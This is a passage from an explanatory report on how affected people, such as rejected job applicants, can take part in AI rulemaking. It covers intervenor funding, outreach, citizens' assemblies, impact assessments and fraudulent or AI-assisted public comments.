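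Birnbaum worked on *proxy discrimination*, in which an AI system treats people differently because of traits that stand in for race or another protected characteristic. When he announced his retirement from the programme, he said that regulators "sort of listen" but that insurers have much more influence, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Longtime consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum to retire from NAIC duties*. This is one person's judgement, but he had taken part for years and had little reason to belittle his own work.

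ThinkAdvisor (2015) noted that some representatives turn down the money to stay independent of the regulators. The NAIC worries more about money from insurers. Its application form asks whether candidates or their close relatives have worked for the industry, and how much they received from each source over three years.

The EU similarly funds participation in standard-setting, including work on AI standards. A 2012 regulation lets the European Commission give grants to European bodies that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses. Each must be a non-profit with a mandate from national organisations in at least two-thirds of member states, currently 18 countries. A body that meets this test has a better claim to speak for others than a self-appointed charity. But the test also excludes new and scattered groups. Rejected job applicants, for example, are unlikely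 to form associations in 18 countries.

Dependence on the funder has become a concern in Brussels. In late 2024 the Commission told environmental charities not to use operating grants from another EU programme to lobby for particular policies. In April 2025 it said that some of the work it had funded involved undue lobbying. A charity that relies on such a grant for most of its budget would have to take these statements seriously, even without a threat to withdraw the money.

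### Public money for lobbying

The legal scholar Heather Gerken, working with Alex Tausanovitch, wanted to give the money to legislators. She gave an early version of the idea in a 2011 speech, published as *Lobbying as the New Campaign Finance* (2012). The idea starts from a theory in Hall and Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), which describes lobbying mainly as free labour for legislators who already agree with the lobbyist, and less as payment or persuasion. A lobbyist supplies the research, the draft text and an estimate of the vote for a bill, so a legislator with limited time is more likely to work on it than on one that nobody has prepared.

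Gerken proposed offering the same help where no rich group provides it. Each member of Congress would get public money to hire any policy consultants they wanted, including people from the oil industry. She doubted that many would choose the oil industry's people, because it already helps for free. Letting members choose would also avoid a constitutional problem, since the government would not have to sort good lobbyists from bad ones.

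Gerken considered two simpler options. Members of Congress could hire more staff, but they might assign the new staff to answer constituents' letters, and the new staff might not know the subject. Congress could expand its research service, but the service is nonpartisan and can't give political advice. She also mentioned the political scientist Bruce Cain's suggestion that public interest groups with enough members should automatically have lobbyists who can work on bills. That would do little for job applicants, who have no membership organisation.

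Congress has not adopted Gerken's plan, so there are no results to judge it by. If each of the 535 members got $200,000 a year, the total would be $107 million. That is a little less than lobbying firms earned from AI-related work in 2025, but the members' money would have to cover every subject from farming to defence. Members would also spend it on problems they already cared about. In Denzau and Munger's model, a legislator whose voters have never heard of hiring software has no reason to hire an expert on it.

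### A levy for an AI proceeding

A fund for AI rules could borrow from several of these programmes. Suppose Congress gave an agency the power to regulate hiring software, and the agency proposed compulsory bias audits. The figures in this example are invented.

Every company with yearly sales of more than $500 million would pay 0.002 percent of its AI sales into the fund. If these companies' AI sales totalled $200 billion a year, the fund would receive $4 million a year. A company with $10 billion in AI sales would pay $200,000, or two cents on every $1,000. Companies would probably pass this on to customers, as utilities do. Startups would pay nothing, and no company could cut its contribution because a group had criticised it.

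An independent board would spend $400,000 a year to run the fund and divide the other $3.6 million among four proceedings, at $900,000 each. No group could receive more than $200,000 in one proceeding. To leave room for newcomers, the board would reserve a third of the money in each proceeding for groups that had won no award in the previous three years.

A group would qualify if it represented people affected by the rule who could not reasonably pay for the work themselves. California's hardship test would need a small change, because a lost job can be a large loss. The board would compare the cost of taking part with what each person could expect to gain from a better rule, not with the size of that person's harm. The group would also have to disclose money from AI companies and their investors, and explain how it would consult the people it represented.

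Suppose a workers' charity applied with a budget of $150,000. The board would advance 40 percent, or $60,000, so the charity could start without a bank loan. After the agency published its final rule, the board would review the work.

| Work | Claimed | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, 300 hours at $300 | $90,000 | $72,000 |
| Statistician, 200 hours at $250 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Finding 40 rejected applicants | $6,000 | $6,000 |
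| Paying them $100 each for an interview | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $150,000 | $132,000 |

Here the board refused to pay for 60 of the lawyer's hours because another group had made the same argument. The board would owe the charity another $72,000, plus interest at a normal borrowing rate if it paid late. If the charity had contributed nothing useful, it would have kept the advance but received nothing more, so the fund and the charity share the risk.

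A contribution would count if it gave the agency evidence or an argument that the agency had to address, even if it disagreed. Paying only winners would encourage groups to ask for what officials already wanted. The rules should also cover cases where the agency drops its proposal. AT&T abandoned a merger in 2011 before California's utility commission could decide on it, then fought in court for years over the commission's awards to consumer groups. The court let groups claim for work that had influenced earlier rulings in the case, but not for everything they had done.

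The cap would limit any incentive to drag out the proceeding, and funded groups would have the same deadlines as everyone else. Some delay is still likely, because officials would have more evidence to read. The delay could hurt job applicants if it postponed a rule that protected them.

The spending could be worthwhile even if it rarely changed a rule. The invented regulation that cost the public $200 million and earned one firm $50 million had a net cost of $150 million, so spending $900,000 to oppose it would pay for itself if that cut the chance of adoption by 0.6 percentage points. But the board could not easily tell whether the spending had that effect, and a fund that paid for weak or duplicate comments would waste money whatever its size.

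Finding the 40 applicants might be the hardest part. Employers and vendors know who they are, and including an appeal in every rejection email would cost little. But when California tried to make utilities include consumer groups' appeals in their billing envelopes, Pacific Gas and Electric objected that this violated its freedom of speech, and in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled in its favor. The agency might do better to require a neutral notice that software had assessed the applicant, with a link to the open proceeding.

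Most federal AI dockets are requests for information, and they may never lead to a decision that a group could contribute to. The fund could still pay for early work, as Maine's programme does for workshops and Washington State's does for general policy discussions. The board could offer 60 fixed grants of $15,000 for the same $900,000, instead of reviewing claims afterwards. Each grant would pay for 50 hours of a lawyer's time. Some groups would take the money and submit very little, but the board could refuse to fund them again.

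## Changing how governments collect views

Paying for lawyers and experts doesn't help a job applicant who never hears about a consultation, or a charity whose comment officials ignore. Governments can also change how they consult, for example by seeking out the people affected and telling them how their views were used. They have rarely done this for AI. *Missing Persons* (Aaronson and Zable, 2023) examined 68 countries and the EU and found 43 national AI strategies. Eighteen governments had tried to involve citizens in drafting theirs, and 13 of those had invited comments from anyone. Only Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay showed how comments had changed the text.

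### Finding people and asking them clearly

Agencies usually publish a notice and wait for responses. Active outreach would mean going to job centres, tenants' groups and legal aid clinics, or putting a notice in letters about benefits.

Governments could also ask questions that the people affected can answer. In 2023 NTIA asked how audits should handle a new hiring tool with no historical data, a question hardly any job applicants could answer. It could also have asked, "Has an employer rejected you within minutes of applying? What reason did it give?" Officials would still need to ask auditors and statisticians the harder question, because applicants' stories can reveal a problem but not how to test for it.

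Under the US Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to ask ten or more people the same questions generally needs approval from the White House budget office, which can take months. General requests for comment in the Federal Register are exempt, so an agency can invite comments from the whole country more easily than it can survey 500 rejected applicants.

Aaronson and Moreno end their comparison of American, Australian and Colombian consultations with seven recommendations. The table lists each one beside what the three governments did.

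| Recommendation | What the governments had tried |
|---|---|
| Teach people about AI and give them clear background material | All three published some. Australia's assumed that readers knew the basics, and Colombia's call for comments did not include the draft |
| Keep a comment portal and a permanent contact | All three took comments online, and NTIA listed staff who could answer questions |
| Advertise widely, using people the public trusts | None. American officials gave speeches at think tanks, and Colombia posted on social media five days before the deadline |
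| Hold regular online town halls | Australia held one |
| Try policy hackathons, public challenges and crowdsourcing | No examples found |
| Design consultations for people without internet access and for marginalised groups | Little sign of it, though Colombia asked respondents about ethnicity and disability |
| Respond to what people say | Australia, in part |

The list is sensible, but these cases don't show which items work. Australia did the most and got about 19 comments per million people, compared with one per million for the American request on open models. But the AI Action Plan drew about 30 per million without any town halls, probably because its subject was broader and organisers had prompted some people to write. A better test of outreach is whether it changes who replies, and a government can check this only if it asks respondents who they are, as Colombia did.

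### Making officials answer

Under a duty to respond, an agency would have to list each distinct request it received, say whether it had accepted the request, and give a reason. American agencies already have a similar duty to people who raise significant points about a proposed rule, but not to those who answer a request for information. Extending the duty to them need not be expensive. If 10,000 comments contained 300 distinct requests and each request took half an hour to answer, the work would take one official about a month.

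Australia came closest, and the expert group it set up after its consultation operated until September 2024. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which only 32 percent of respondents thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation.

Officials can satisfy such a duty with stock phrases. Publishing the responses in draft would help, because a charity could then point out that officials had misread its request before the rule became final. Colombia published its final roadmap too quickly to allow this.

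### Opening up private meetings

Some regulators already limit private lobbying. At the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet companies, anyone who discusses certain pending rules with officials has to file a summary in the public docket, usually within two business days. In rate cases, California's utility commission has required commissioners who met privately with one party to offer the others meetings of similar length.

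An agency writing rules on hiring software could adopt both practices. If Workday met an official about bias audits, a workers' charity would see the summary and could ask for its own meeting, though it would still need someone to send. A complete ban on private meetings would probably go too far, because a data worker who had signed a confidentiality agreement might speak to officials only in private.

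Lobbying reports could also include more detail. Ireland requires lobbyists to report every four months which officials they contacted, on what subject, and what result they wanted. American reports could add the same details and a rough breakdown of spending by subject. A company that spent $900,000 in a quarter, mostly on a tax bill, might then report that $90,000 went to lobbying on AI. This would help journalists and rival groups far more than a job applicant, who is unlikely to read the reports.

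### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is rather like a jury for policy. Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen households and draw members by lot from the people who volunteer. They adjust the draw so that the group matches the population by age, sex, education and other traits. Members hear from experts and campaigners, question them, talk in small groups and vote on recommendations.

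Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK in 2019. Organisers wrote to 30,000 households, about 1,750 people volunteered, and a computer picked 110. Members got £150 for each weekend, and the project cost about £520,000. Olson's problem mostly doesn't apply to the people chosen, because the organisers find them and pay for their time. But most households never reply, and matching volunteers to the population by age and education can't remove every difference between people who volunteer and people who don't.

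In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, held two five-day citizens' juries on AI, each with 18 members. The organisers asked whether a system should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. Jurors mostly preferred accuracy when software diagnosed strokes or matched kidneys to patients, but mostly preferred an explanation when it shortlisted job applicants or helped to decide how to treat offenders. The regulator drew on the results in its non-binding 2020 guidance, which advises organisations to fit their explanations to the setting.

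Belgium held a larger panel in early 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU ministers. Sixty randomly chosen people met for three weekends and produced nine main messages, broadly in favour of ambitious but responsible development of AI. Negotiators had agreed the substance of the AI Act the previous December, so the panel came too late to affect it. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, ran an 11-member People's Panel on AI around the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The panel's seven recommendations included a global body to govern AI and a central role for citizens in British AI policy. However, the government had not commissioned the panel and had no duty to reply.

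The British juries probably had more effect because the regulator asked them a narrow question that it had to answer anyway. A government can easily welcome a broad vision of AI and then not act on it.

Random selection also draws from the whole public, so an assembly may include few or none of the people harmed. If biased hiring software had rejected one adult in 200 during the past year, a 60-member assembly would have a 26 percent chance of including any of them. Organisers could invite rejected applicants as witnesses, or draw a separate panel from recent job applicants.

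### Asking people before a system goes into use

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and how anyone can complain. They must then notify a regulator of the results.

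The European Parliament wanted this to include consultation. Its 2023 version would have required organisations to involve representatives of the people affected as far as possible, and to give bodies such as equality regulators and unions six weeks to respond. The final Act only suggests, in its introductory text, that organisations could involve such groups where appropriate. EU data protection law has used similar wording since 2018, leaving the decision to the organisation that wants to use the system.

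As of December 2026, no organisation has to carry out an Article 27 assessment. The duty was due to start in August, but the Digital Omnibus postponed it to December 2027, along with the other rules for systems such as hiring software. Even then, the duty will not cover most job applicants, since it will apply to a public hospital that ranks applicants with AI but not to a supermarket that does the same.

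Two other duties in the Act may help applicants more. Organisations must tell people when they use such systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Both duties have the same postponed start date.

### Comments that machines write

A language model can explain a proposed rule to someone without a lawyer and turn their experience into a clear comment. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 1159* (2026) that this may be especially valuable for people with disabilities. The committee also described Objector, a British service that scans planning applications and writes objections in minutes. Its founders built it after spending hundreds of hours objecting to a building near their home.

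Tools that make comments cheaper to write help people who already want to comment. They won't bring in many others, because in the earlier example even a $1 comment cost more than the $0.20 a person could expect to gain. Companies can use the same tools to write longer comments, which could worsen Wagner's information capture.

The tools also make it easier to invent supporters, though people did this before language models were common. In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal *net neutrality*, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. An industry-funded campaign supporting the repeal produced about 8.5 million of these, and one college student opposing it sent 7.7 million under made-up names. The state fined companies that had helped with the industry's campaign,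 but Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) criticized the fines as far too light.

In the best-documented recent case involving AI, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7 to 5 in June 2025 against charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the fees through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for campaigns, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report reprinted by Government Technology. Staff wrote to about 175 of the named senders to check that the comments were theirs. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the messages, as Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* also reported.

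Five replies are too few to show how many comments were false. Even if those five people were typical, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. It is also unclear what the AI did, and the regulator never firmly concluded that AI wrote the comments. People inside the agency thought the messages had almost certainly influenced the vote, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, and the campaign's organiser said almost 40 local governments opposed the plan. The regulator covers more than 17 million people, according to Canary Media, so even 20,000 genuine comments would have come from about one resident in 850.

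Twenty-two state and local officials later asked California's attorney general to investigate this campaign and a similar one, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club had supported the fees. In the second campaign, near San Francisco, a resident told the San Francisco Chronicle that someone had forged a letter in their name.

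People can often submit fraudulent comments without AI. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that nearly 12,000 comments in favour of a 2026 federal rule on retirement savings followed five templates, and that some carried dead people's names. Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the count of comments received on Regulations.gov by claiming that an attached file represented up to 999,999 people. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this and raised one docket's count from 310 to more than a million. The agency that runs the site has removed the question that allowed this, but it hasn't corrected the old totals.

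### How agencies can respond to fakes

Under California's SB 1159, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, an AI system doesn't count as a "person" who may comment to state and local bodies, and nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person took part. People may still use AI for their own comments if they send no more than an ordinary person would, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed an earlier version, arguing that it made it harder to participate without doing much about fraud. Legislators later added the protection for people's own use of AI and the ban on impersonation.

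The Los Angeles regulator is considering verifying that each commenter is human. This would make fraud harder but might frighten off an applicant who doesn't want employers to find their complaint. An agency could confirm people's identities privately and then publish their comments without names.

Officials could also stop treating the number of comments as a vote. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that American law does not require them to consider the number. Ignoring it would remove much of the reward for sending 20,000 copies of the same comment. It would not stop invented personal stories, which officials can't easily check against data. Such stories are a particular danger for rejected applicants, whose main evidence is their own experience. Confirmed interviews would be more reliable than anonymous comments.

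### Comments that machines read

Marcum and Paine found that federal agencies published an average of 1.52 million comments a year on proposed rules from 2016 to 2025, up from about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007. Language models can sort these comments, remove duplicates and summarise what each group wants.

A summary may leave out the people who are hardest to find. Suppose 20 of 10,000 comments, or 0.2 percent, come from applicants rejected by software. A summary of the main themes would probably omit them. If an official instead asks a model to find such comments, and it finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, the official would read about 118 comments, including 18 of the 20. One person whom Erickson (2026) interviewed uses AI this way, "kind of like an indexing tool", and not to read the letters for them.

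Someone also has to be responsible for the mistakes made by tools that analyse public comments. For *Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation*, Guridi, Cheyre and Yang (2024) interviewed seven political appointees and 13 career officials in Chile and Uruguay about these tools. The appointees wanted to show the public a fair and modern process, while the career officials wanted to work faster and with more empathy. Each group blamed the other for the slow adoption of the tools, and neither had a clear idea of who should deal with any harm the tools caused.

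American agencies that use AI also face a legal risk. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions in which agencies used AI. Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype* argues that an agency may have to explain in court how it prompted a tool and checked the answers. Skerry wrote it for Public Citizen, which opposes any use of AI by agencies in rulemaking. In October 2026, ACUS, which advises federal agencies on procedure, asked for public comments on how agencies process comments. Its project covers their use of AI, according to the blog Notice & Comment.

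### Participation without power

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in city programmes, wrote that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process". Her ladder has eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve people. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can hear and speak, but officials still decide. On the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, people share in the decision or make it themselves.

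Most of the remedies above fall in the middle of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. Online dockets and assemblies whose advice officials may ignore are both forms of consultation. Letting consumer groups speak but not vote on Europe's AI standards committee is close to what Arnstein called placation. Local votes on data centres come nearest to citizen control.

Mona Sloane and colleagues applied a similar criticism to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warned of "participation-washing", in which organisations involve people to make a system look fair without giving them power over it. They also pointed out that much participation in AI is unpaid work, such as labelling pictures to prove one is human.

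Official language can hide the same problem. *Who's at stake?* (Taylor, Vollmer and colleagues, 2025) compared the use of the word "stakeholder" in 194 British technology policy documents with the sources those documents cited. It found that companies dominated the contributions, even though the documents often referred to a wide range of stakeholders. Citations are only a rough guide to influence, because officials may cite views they reject and use ideas they never cite.

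A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder isn't necessarily fairer. Giving neighbours control over a housing project, for example, could shut out people who need homes but don't live there yet. Arnstein also admitted that the ladder was a simplification, since the powerful disagree among themselves about what they want, and so do the powerless.

People can gain power through courts and unions without waiting for officials to consult them. Illinois lets people sue over the misuse of biometric data, such as face scans, without proving that they lost money. In 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement with Facebook over facial recognition, and about 1.6 million people claimed a share. Filing a claim took less work than writing a useful public comment, and claimants received several hundred dollars each.

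Unions can also make gains after a defeat. According to *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), a year after vetoing SB 7, Newsom signed new limits on how employers use AI to fire and monitor workers, though unions did not get everything they had asked for.

These routes may well protect weak groups better than another questionnaire would, but they depend on someone taking part in politics first. The American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois campaigned for the biometric law before anyone could sue under it.

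### Which remedy suits which obstacle

The table gives a judgement based on this evidence, since nobody has tested these remedies against one another.

| Obstacle | Best remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know that software harmed them | Compulsory notice of automated decisions, followed by outreach | Knowing that software took part doesn't show that it was wrong |
| Taking part costs too much | Public funding, simpler questions, paid panels | Someone has to choose whom to pay |
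| People lack access to officials | Public records of meetings and equal time for other groups | A group still needs staff to send |
| Officials don't listen | Written reasons while the rule can still change, backed by courts, unions or votes | Officials can give reasons and still refuse |

Rejected applicants need notice first, because they cannot benefit from the other remedies until they know they are affected. More outreach would do little for artists, who already comment in large numbers. Requiring officials to answer comments would help them more. To hear from data workers abroad, who take a risk by speaking in public, officials would have to pay for confidential interviews in places such as Nairobi.
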